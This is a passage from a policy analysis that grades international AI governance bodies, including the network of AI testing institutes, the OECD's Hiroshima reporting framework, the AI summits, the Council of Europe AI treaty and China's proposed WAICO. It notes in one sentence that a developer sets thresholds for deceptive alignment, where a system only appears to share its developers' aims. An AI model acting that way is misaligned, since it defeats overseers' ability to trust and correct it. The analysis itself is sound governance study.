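The third model in the seven-model typology is the coordination of policy and regulation. One common way to coordinate without a treaty is a regulatory network, in which national regulators align their rules and help one another enforce them. In the Basel Committee, for example, central banks and bank supervisors agree on standards such as how much capital banks should hold, and each country then writes the standards into its own rules. The agreements are not legally binding, but they have influence because the officials who make them, or their colleagues, can apply them at home.

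Specialists from different governments similarly settle technical questions among themselves in the Network, but most of its members have no rules to enforce. If the British institute and the EU AI Office agreed on how to test a model for hacking skills, the AI Office could use the method to supervise companies, while the British institute could use it only in its own tests and advice.

The Network therefore partly fits the model. It aligns technical practice, which is part of coordinating standards, but does not align national rules or help states apply them. Before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members seek consensus on companies' safety frameworks. That would have brought the Network closer to policy, whereas the 2026 guidance covers how to run a test but not what should happen afterwards.

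The Network has a good reason to work on measurement first, because countries cannot share a pass mark while their tests give different scores. The pilot supports this. But the work only prepares for coordinated rules. The Network's grade could improve if more members gained legal powers or their governments wrote the guidance into law.

### A small, scattered version of the AI Safety Project

The network can also be compared with proposals for joint research, particularly Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project, which would have brought researchers together and had its own computing power and access to companies' models.

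The Network has come closest to what scholars proposed in bringing researchers together. Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors to the agent exercise, 33 of whom had also worked on the language exercise, so a core group from seven of the members has gained some shared experience. The institutes also divided the work properly. In the cybersecurity strand, for instance, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the tests, and teams in Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts. Any one institute would have struggled to judge answers in Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi. But the contributors remain employees of their own institutions, and there is no joint laboratory.

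The institutes share computing power even less. The reports describe institutes that ran tests on their own systems and exchanged code and results. They do share software. Inspect, built by Britain's institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore, are both open to anyone. This is enough for small exercises on existing models, but the Safety Project was meant to have the means for research on a much larger scale.

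Access to models is the widest gap. Every model the Network names in its exercises was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it. The agent exercise also used closed models, but nothing suggests that their developers gave the Network special access. National institutes negotiate their own access. The American institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how the British and American institutes have also both worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on safeguards. Government testing matters most in these arrangements, which are outside the Network.

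The Network is therefore a partial fit for joint research as well. It has done research across borders, so the grade of "no body" does not apply. But it has studied how to test AI far more than how to make AI safer, and it lacks most of the defining features of the proposed Safety Project.

### Model access and talent

Ho and colleagues foresaw difficulty in getting the Safety Project access to companies' models, and a risk that it would divert safety researchers from the companies building frontier AI.

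Getting access to AI models has been at least as hard as feared. In June 2026, Anthropic offered the EU access to its Mythos model after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later when the American government imposed export controls, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In September, Anthropic did not give the British institute a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to test before release and did not explain why, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

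The same month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The White House wanted to be sure the models were secure before anyone shared them abroad, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The October reversal followed British lobbying. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident that his institute would be able to test the latest models. But NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

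These episodes show that a company's consent is not enough to guarantee access, because its home government can overrule it. An agreement between developers and an international laboratory would have had the same weakness unless the United States had also signed it. Membership in the Network did not prevent this either, since Britain and the EU lost access even though they and the United States are all members.

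Critics draw different lessons from this. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Mandatory testing would help the EU, which has a law to enforce, more than a small country whose market a developer could do without, and it would not stop Washington from restricting exports. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that Britain's institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right about capacity, keeping models from the British testers also deprives Americans of a second opinion.

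There is much less evidence on talent. The exercises relied on people whom governments or their partners already employed, and nothing suggests that they drew researchers away from AI companies. But this hardly tests the concern, which was about a laboratory large enough to compete with those companies for staff. The exercises are more likely to divert the institutes' own staff from testing new models, since they can spend weeks translating tasks and grading old ones, though members without access to new models lose little by this.

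### What the change of name meant

The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and observers disagreed about what this meant. Officially, members were concentrating on the science of measurement so that it could keep up with AI. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* discusses trust, adoption and the benefits of AI, and uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name. The news service MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described this as a change of mandate as well as of name.

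The suspicion of a retreat is understandable because the two most prominent members had already renamed their institutes. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It later dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's industry consortium, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as part of a continuing shift. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said that it would focus on the most serious risks, not bias or free speech, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*.

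Both countries still work on the dangers of AI after these changes. The British institute tests models for misuse, and one of the American consortium's six working groups deals with chemical and biological security. Another group covers bias in generative tools, a subject the British institute has left aside.

The Network's own record mostly supports the official account. Its members said as early as the 2024 pilot, before Donald Trump returned to office, that they were more interested in methods than in safety results, and they said so again in both later exercises. The new name describes this work more accurately than the old one did. But the emphasis in the members' statements has shifted from helping governments understand risks and "minimize harm" in 2024 to supporting trusted adoption in 2026.

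The new name may also have helped to keep the United States involved. The American institute was not listed as a participant in two exercises, but it hosted the meeting that confirmed the change. The 2026 guidance builds most notably on a draft by the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) said that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected much of the American institute's work, and that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. No published account gives this as the reason for the name change. If it was the reason, the compromise seems acceptable, because common methods for testing AI would be much less useful without the country that has the most leading developers.

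The change also left China outside the Network. China attended the Bletchley Park summit but was not among the initial members, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out, and the ten members are still the same. The members can test Chinese models whose developers publish the weights, and they have tested other models in Mandarin. But China has had no say in the methods and could easily reject an unwelcome result as the work of its rivals.

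One way around this might be to work through the UN. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the Network one of the most tangible innovations to come out of the AI summits and proposes linking it to the UN Panel. Two of the Panel's 40 members are Chinese, so through such a link Chinese scientists could at least comment on the methods without their government joining a group the United States might not want it in.

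## The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework at the OECD

The OECD runs the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework to follow up on a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. Developers describe in writing how they manage the risks of their AI systems, and the OECD publishes their answers. This is less demanding for developers than letting members of the Network test a new model, which most members can do only if its developer agrees.

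### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023 and issued a code of conduct for AI developers that October. The code lists eleven actions, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). These include identifying risks, watching for weaknesses after release, publishing reports, sharing information about incidents and helping people recognize AI-generated content. The code is soft law, so companies did not have to follow it, and at first outsiders had no organized way to find out whether they did.

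G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 asked the OECD to develop tools for "monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct" by organizations that committed to it voluntarily. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with experts from business, universities and civil society, and tested it that summer on 20 organizations from ten countries. The organizations included global technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). The OECD then set out to compare the draft with other reporting schemes so that companies would not have to answer the same questions twice.

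The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, and version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. Companies helped design it. Microsoft, for example, worked in the informal task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. Company involvement probably made the questions easier to answer, but it also gave companies a say in how much they would have to disclose. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that seventeen organizations had joined the task force for the first version, but fewer than half of them filed a report in the first cycle. The assessment is a joint project of two American research organizations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

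### What companies report and what the OECD checks

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* gives the full list.

| Section | Questions | Example of what a company describes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it tests a system before moving it beyond development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects unreleased models from theft |
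| Transparency about advanced systems | 5 | Where its training data came from |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How it tells others about incidents and misuse |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated material |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | What it spends effort on, such as security or fairness |
| Human and global interests | 4 | How its projects support the UN's development goals |

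Companies could choose how much to write and whether to describe one model or the whole organization. Only one question, on whether they use incident reports to identify risks, had a yes-or-no box.

Anyone can read the reports on the OECD's website. Bogen and colleagues expect them to be most useful to businesses choosing an AI supplier, to researchers and policymakers, and to other developers who want to know how their rivals handle risk. But they found that companies were unsure which of these readers they were writing for. One document can easily fail to meet the needs of both a procurement manager, who needs to know a product's limits, and a safety researcher, who wants test results.

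The OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them, according to its *Browse Reports* page. The company is solely responsible for what it submits, and on the original form it ticked a box to confirm that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge. Participants can receive recognition under a HAIP brand, but the OECD states that this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the code.

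The published rules include no penalty for a false report. A company that misleads the public might break consumer-protection law in its own country, but a national regulator would have to discover the falsehood and bring a case. A company that files no report simply doesn't appear on the list.

### Who has reported

| Date | Reports published |
|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | 19 |
| September 2025 | 20 |
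| Late November 2025 | 24 |
| End of 2025 | 25 |
| 2 October 2026 | 56, of which 31 followed the launch of version 2.0 |

These totals count reports, and some organizations have filed twice. At least 15 of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025 had filed again by early October 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google probably had too. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and several others had not, although the OECD invites companies to update their reports every year.

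Participation seems to depend a good deal on which governments promote the scheme. Japan started the process, and Japanese organizations filed nine of the 25 reports in 2025, while French organizations filed none. In 2026 France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, and French organizations had filed nine reports by early October.

When the OECD launched version 2.0, more than 50 organizations, named in OECD (2026), had pledged to use it. About 20 of them had a new report listed by early October. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had pledged but not reported. Anthropic reported without appearing on the list of pledges, so the pledges were a poor guide to who would report.

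Meta and xAI have not filed a report under either version. Nor has any Chinese developer, and the rules seem to exclude them because a participant must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The rules also exclude organizations from some countries in the Friends Group, which Japan has gathered from governments that support the process. The group had 66 members by March 2026. When Bogen and colleagues published their assessment in January 2026, organizations from 13 member countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, were ineligible.

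The list of reporting organizations includes a preparatory school in South Korea and the operator of the Paris metro. A school that uses AI has good reason to think about its risks, but a reader learns more about how the most capable systems are managed from one report by a frontier developer than from twenty by its customers. The total number of reports is therefore a weak measure of the framework's success.

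### One question, two answers

The first question in the original questionnaire was how an organization defines or classifies the risks of AI, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic and OpenAI both answered on 15 April 2025. The table compares their reports, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | One sentence | About 300 words |
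| Kinds of risk | None named; a pointer to the company's Transparency Hub, a collection of its policies | Eight, including privacy, bias, and help with cyber or biological attacks |
| Levels of risk | None named | "High" models need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and "Critical" ones before further development |
| What makes a risk unreasonable | Not stated | A risk above the company's tolerance, which it does not specify |

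The two answers cannot be compared as filed. Anthropic's answer points to its Transparency Hub, where the company explains that models which reach certain capability thresholds will get additional safeguards. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels work in much the same way, so the large difference between the answers comes mostly from how the companies filled in the form. Scoring the reports by detail would have put OpenAI far ahead without showing which company was more careful.

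Anthropic reasonably did not want to repeat material it had already written, and it answered most of the other questions with similar references. But a company can change its website at any time, and a report made up of references then no longer shows what the company's policy was on the day it reported.

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, some for misuse and others for deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims. OpenAI also uses thresholds, but the two companies' answers do not show which company's are stricter, and more detail would not have settled this. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the strictness of that requirement depends on what the company considers sufficient.

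All three companies answered "yes" to the question about incident reports. Their answers are comparable, but they don't show how many reports the companies received or what the companies did about them.

### What the reviewers found

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), the OECD's own analysis, summarizes the practices that the first 20 organizations described under the questionnaire's seven headings. The OECD states on one of its web pages that the analysis covers all 25 first-version reports, but five of those came later. According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information through their contracts with clients.

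According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier post on the first 19 reports, several companies were using AI to test other AI systems. Companies that serve consumers often published documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses tended to inform clients privately. Openness about training data was inconsistent, and only a few large companies had adopted technical tools for verifying AI-generated content.

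These findings are useful for seeing what companies claim to do, but they are much weaker evidence of what companies actually do, because the OECD had not verified the reports it was summarizing. For instance, all 19 organizations in the first round reported several layers of protection against risk. This could mean that good practice is universal among them, or that no company would report otherwise in a public document.

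*A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that the reports varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. It also notes that companies emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If EU legislation did influence them, some of the reported practices exist because of binding law, and the voluntary framework only made them easier to see.

Bogen and colleagues used a wider range of sources. They read the 24 reports published by late November 2025, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or who worked for AI developers, organisations that use AI or civil society groups. About half of the survey respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. They had been recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so they were probably more interested in AI governance than most people in the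 field. Awareness among others in the field may therefore be lower.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links. Most organizations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were only trying out. They described tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would show whether their safeguards worked.

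The largest developers faced intense public scrutiny and had the staff to answer fully, but they sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies and referred readers to their existing public documents. Some small companies treated the report partly as advertising. Bogen and colleagues blame the form for some of the vagueness, because many questions were about whether a company did something, not how.

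They still consider the framework a significant advance and want to improve it rather than replace it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, are general donors to Brookings, and one co-author has since moved to Amazon's cloud business. Neither fact seems to have softened the criticism of large developers.

### Tick-boxes in version 2.0

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* addresses several of these complaints. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that put the applications to use, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to it. It also replaces many open questions with lists of options. Bogen and colleagues had recommended both changes, but participants in the first round had too, so the changes may not be due to the assessment.

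The original opening question now has checkboxes, including one for companies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Based on what they wrote in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all tick it. Their answers would then be comparable, but readers couldn't tell from the checkbox how the companies' thresholds differ. The OECD has therefore added a question for companies to answer in writing about where they draw the line between acceptable and unreasonable risk. This question is better than the original because it is narrower, though companies can still answer it vaguely.

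Some of the new questions deal with AI agents, including one on how a company assesses risks when several agents interact. Another is whether any of the Network's institutes took part in testing. The OECD could check that answer by asking the institute, which would be an easy first step towards verification, but its published procedure does not provide for this.

The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026. It does not appear to have published the analysis by early October.

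### A norm with a weak monitor

The Hiroshima AI Process needs two grades, because the G7 wrote a norm and the OECD collects reports on how companies follow it.

The Hiroshima process fully fits the model of political consensus-building and norm-setting. Governments agreed in writing on how AI developers should behave, which the Global Dialogue has not achieved. Seven rich democracies and the EU wrote the code, and the other members of the Friends Group could only endorse it afterwards. This makes the code less globally representative, but the model does not require universal membership. The process also supports Maas and Villalobos's warning that states would rather adapt existing organizations than create new ones.

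It is harder to say how far the framework provides compliance monitoring. Self-reporting by states was the mildest option that Ho and colleagues considered. The OECD's framework goes further in one respect, because companies report directly rather than through governments. But monitoring normally includes judging whether someone has complied, which the OECD does not do.

A partial fit seems fairer than "no body", though one could also argue for the latter on these grounds. The framework gathers information that a monitor would need and publishes it in one place, where a journalist or a rival can challenge it. Transparency under soft law should work this way. The institution cannot punish a company, but it can make it easier for others to use the company's statements against it. This depends on statements specific enough to be proved wrong, and many of the first reports contained few of them.

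### What peer review would add

The FATF, which sets standards against money laundering, also relies on soft law, but its members check one another's compliance. Experts from other countries read a country's laws and then visit to interview officials and banks. They assess whether the country has adopted the rules the standards call for and, separately, whether those rules work. The country can dispute the draft report, but the members discuss it together and publish a final version with ratings.

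The FATF can put a country with serious failings on its warning list. Banks elsewhere may then examine customers from that country more closely, which makes payments and investment slower and more expensive. Governments that would ignore a critical report often change their laws to avoid these effects.

Outside assessors of AI companies could address the two biggest gaps that Bogen and colleagues found by checking whether a safeguard was in use or only planned, and by looking for evidence that it worked. A public rating would also give companies a reason to improve, and a list of those that refused to take part would put more pressure on Meta or xAI to join than they face now.

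Bogen and colleagues recount that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organizations and met objections when they suggested ranking or scoring the reports. Companies resist partly out of self-interest, since a score would expose the weaker ones. But a score based on unverified reports would also reward whoever wrote best, as the answers from Anthropic and OpenAI show, so the reports would have to be verified first.

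Copying the FATF would be difficult. It reviews governments, and most governments have no AI rules to examine. If reviewers examined companies instead, they would need access to trade secrets, and many of the people qualified to assess a frontier developer work for one of its competitors. The OECD has experience with reviews between governments, including under its Anti-Bribery Convention, but that convention binds the states that join it.

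With no banks to put pressure on companies, large customers may be the closest substitute. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and big companies should consider good reports when they award contracts. They also want companies to state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found. Together, these measures would give companies a commercial reason to get some outside assessment without a new treaty, but developers that sell mainly to consumers would feel little pressure.

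### Better habits or better publicity

Supporters of voluntary reporting expect it to change how companies work internally. To answer the 39 questions, a company has to find out who is responsible for each risk, which may reveal risks that nobody is responsible for. Participants told the OECD that reporting helped them coordinate internally and clarify roles, and the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents this as one of the scheme's main benefits. Answering the same questions can also lead companies towards common terms, which later rules could use. Most of the leading American developers answered the questions within a few months in 2025, when a demanding scheme might have attracted almost nobody.

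Critics reply that companies receive recognition for disclosing information whether or not it is true. A careless company with a good communications team can file a report similar to a careful company's and receive recognition under the same brand. A company that admits to a gap may look worse than one that doesn't mention it. CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step but argued that voluntary commitments cannot adequately protect human rights and urged the G7 to make the principles enforceable by law.

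The critics have the stronger case on the evidence so far. The claims about better habits come from companies that chose to report, many of which already had safety policies to describe. The OECD's next review could test these claims, because more than a dozen organizations have now reported under both versions. It could look for practices that these organizations had only planned in 2025 and were using by 2026. The change of questionnaire will make this comparison harder, and it may be impossible for answers that consist of links.

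## The AI summits, the Council of Europe treaty and China's proposed AI organization

Governments have also held a series of AI summits, negotiated a human rights treaty on AI through the Council of Europe, and signed an agreement to set up an AI organization in Shanghai at China's initiative. None of these neatly matches any of the 2023 models, so a comparison that left them out would make the typologies look better than they are.

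### Summits without a secretariat

The AI summits have no charter, permanent staff or fixed membership. A government offers to host, then invites the guests, chooses the themes and organizes the event. In New Delhi in February 2026, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the next summit and the United Arab Emirates the one after, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss government plans to spend almost 6 million francs on the Geneva summit. It has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, in charge of carrying out its plans, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

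| Place and date | Name | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | A declaration that both the United States and China signed; the request that led to the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | The statement of intent behind the Network; safety commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | A joint statement that the United States and Britain did not sign |
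| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Hosts announced for 2027 and 2028 |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Not yet held |

Only the first summit had "safety" in its name. The Geneva summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. A summit host can change the subject on its own, whereas a standing organization would have to negotiate the change with its members. This makes the series unreliable for anyone who wants steady work on one problem, but it also gave India control of the agenda for a year, which the G7 could not have done.

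The summits' most concrete attempt to set norms is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 developers agreed in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI all signed, although none has filed a report under the OECD's scheme. Many companies have since published frameworks, but some might have done so anyway. The summits have no staff to follow up if a company breaks its promise.

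Judging by the first two, the summits fully fit the model of political consensus-building and norm-setting. Governments agreed on texts, and companies accepted written norms. The United States and China also both signed the Bletchley declaration, which the G7 could not achieve with its code of conduct because China is not a member.

One objection is that a summit lasts only a day or two, while the test requires an operating body. *International AI Institutions* counts the G7 as an institution, although it has no charter or secretariat either. But the G7 presidency rotates automatically among fixed members, while an AI summit happens only if someone volunteers to host it. The gaps between summits are also growing, from less than seven months between Bletchley and Seoul to a planned sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva.

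Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who presented the plans for the Geneva summit, said Switzerland wanted to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue. Such processes would give the summit series some of the structure it lacks, although one host cannot bind the next. Rösti also called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process at the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The Dialogue's next session, in New York, will end less than seven weeks before the Geneva summit opens, and many of the same officials will presumably have to prepare for both.

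The typology describes what leaders do at a summit better than what the summits have achieved. The summits' most lasting results are the Safety Report and the Network. *International AI Institutions* says that political forums can help start negotiations on other institutions, but it is referring to stricter regimes, and the summits produced informal bodies without any treaty negotiations.

The closest precedent in the review may be the Lysøen Declaration of 1998, in which Canada and Norway started a small group that grew to eleven governments and several campaign organizations. The review credits this group with an outsized influence on several international agreements, including the ban on anti-personnel landmines. That seems generous, since governments signed the landmine ban in 1997, the year before the group started. The link between the AI summits and what they produced is much easier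 to document.

### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It began work on an AI treaty in 2019 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American countries took part in the drafting, according to the Council of Europe, but China did not.

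The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) is the first legally binding international treaty devoted to AI. Countries that join it, known as parties, must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The table shows the treaty's main duties and how much freedom it leaves governments.

| Subject | What a party must do | Freedom it keeps |
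|---|---|---|
| Public authorities and firms acting for them | Apply the convention to their AI activities | May exempt activities that protect national security; defence is outside the treaty |
| Other private companies | Address the risks and impacts of their AI | May apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" |
| Systems not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Can leave most research and development alone |
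| People whom AI decisions affect | Provide ways to complain, and enough information to contest a decision | Can fit remedies into its own legal system |
| Unacceptable uses | Assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed | Need not adopt one |
| Oversight at home | Set up an independent body with adequate powers | Chooses the body |

The rule on private companies has drawn the most criticism. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, expects exemptions, including for most private-sector activities, to limit the treaty's effectiveness. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the provision a "get-out clause". The treaty is a little stronger than these descriptions suggest, since every party must address the risks from private companies and declare how it will do so. But the "other appropriate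 measures" it allows could mean a demanding law or voluntary guidelines.

The declarations so far differ. Norway will apply the convention's principles directly to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine said it would take other appropriate measures but did not specify them, according to the Dutch government's treaty database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty therefore adds little to what EU law already requires. It could change more in a country without an AI law, but such a country can also choose the looser option of other measures.

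The exemption for research matters at least as much for the dangers that most concerned Ho and colleagues. A developer may discover during training that a model can help design a weapon, and by then someone may already have stolen the model. The convention would generally not apply at that stage. It was written to protect people from unfair or unaccountable uses of AI, so it should not be judged as a failed attempt at a safety agency.

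### One ratification out of five

A country that signs the convention supports its aims but becomes fully bound only by ratifying it. By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a report by the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua.

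The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state and no EU country has signed separately, so the three would have to come from members outside the EU that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so even if four more signatories had ratified in October 2026, the convention would have taken effect only in February 2027.

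The delay partly reflects ordinary procedure. North Macedonia signed in May 2026 and then planned a legal analysis and changes to national law before ratifying, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The delay may also be political. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is binding in form, but for now it works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting the first AI treaty before the body that would examine their conduct exists.

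Signing still has some legal effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This obligation is easy to meet because the Council of Europe treaty's duties are so flexible. The United States looks unlikely to ratify the treaty under an administration whose technology adviser has rejected global governance of AI.

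### A treaty body with weak monitoring

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, with support from the Council of Europe's secretariat. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, consider amendments, hold public hearings and help settle disputes amicably. It cannot inspect an AI system or punish anyone. Parties do not have to follow its recommendations, and they can leave the convention with a little over three months' notice.

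The Council of Europe's summary says the Conference will determine how far countries are implementing the convention. The treaty text more modestly refers to facilitating implementation and identifying problems. How closely the Conference examines countries' implementation would therefore depend largely on its rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus within a year. If those rules provided for public questions about each national report, the Conference could embarrass a government that hadn't put its measures into practice. Without such questions, the reports might be no more informative than the weaker company reports at the OECD.

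The convention's requirements for domestic supervision are stronger. Independent national bodies must oversee compliance and have the powers and resources to do so. This is the closest the treaty comes to enforcement, and it would probably work best in countries that already have capable regulators.

The Council of Europe's work on the treaty should be graded separately from the Conference's work, which has not begun. The Council's work fully fits the model of political consensus-building and norm-setting, because governments negotiated a text about how to respond to AI and 21 signatories have endorsed it. The G7 earned the same grade with a voluntary code, and it would be odd to grade a treaty lower because it was meant to be binding.

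The Conference has no grade because it does not exist. If it begins work as the treaty sets out, it would partly fit the third model, coordination of policy and regulation, because it would help countries apply common principles without making their rules the same. It would fit the enforcement model at most weakly, because governments would only report on themselves.

The seven-model review lists conferences of treaty parties under political consensus-building, not coordination. That label is too narrow for the Council of Europe treaty, because its parties would be discussing how to carry out duties they had already accepted. But "coordination" suggests more uniformity than the treaty requires. Neither label fits well because the review sorts institutions by function, and a single treaty can set a norm, help countries apply it and monitor them a little.

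### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a global AI cooperation organization on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be headquartered there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization. The Council of Europe treaty was opened for signature after five years of work, although its drafters had to agree on detailed duties for the parties.

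The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan are among the Asian members. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Their signatures bring the total to at least 34. The United States is not a member.

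WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an article from RCC, a communications body that links former Soviet states. These aims leave open whether WAICO would write standards, train officials, supply computing power or mainly hold meetings. WAICO could pursue them by supplying cheap access to Chinese models or by hosting an annual conference.

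The governments had only signed an agreement when some coverage in July described WAICO as already established. There is no sign that the organization had a working secretariat or had produced anything by early October 2026, so under the test it counts as announced and matches no model yet. This is not a judgement on its prospects. China has a strong interest in making it work, and a host government with money can open an office quickly.

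If WAICO begins work, its aims suggest it would fit political consensus-building and the seventh model, distribution of benefits and access. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), from the Greek technology publication InfoCom. China, not WAICO, made that offer. But if WAICO ran such programmes itself, with several members paying for them and deciding who benefits, there would be a good case that it at least partly fits the seventh model.

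### Rival or alternative

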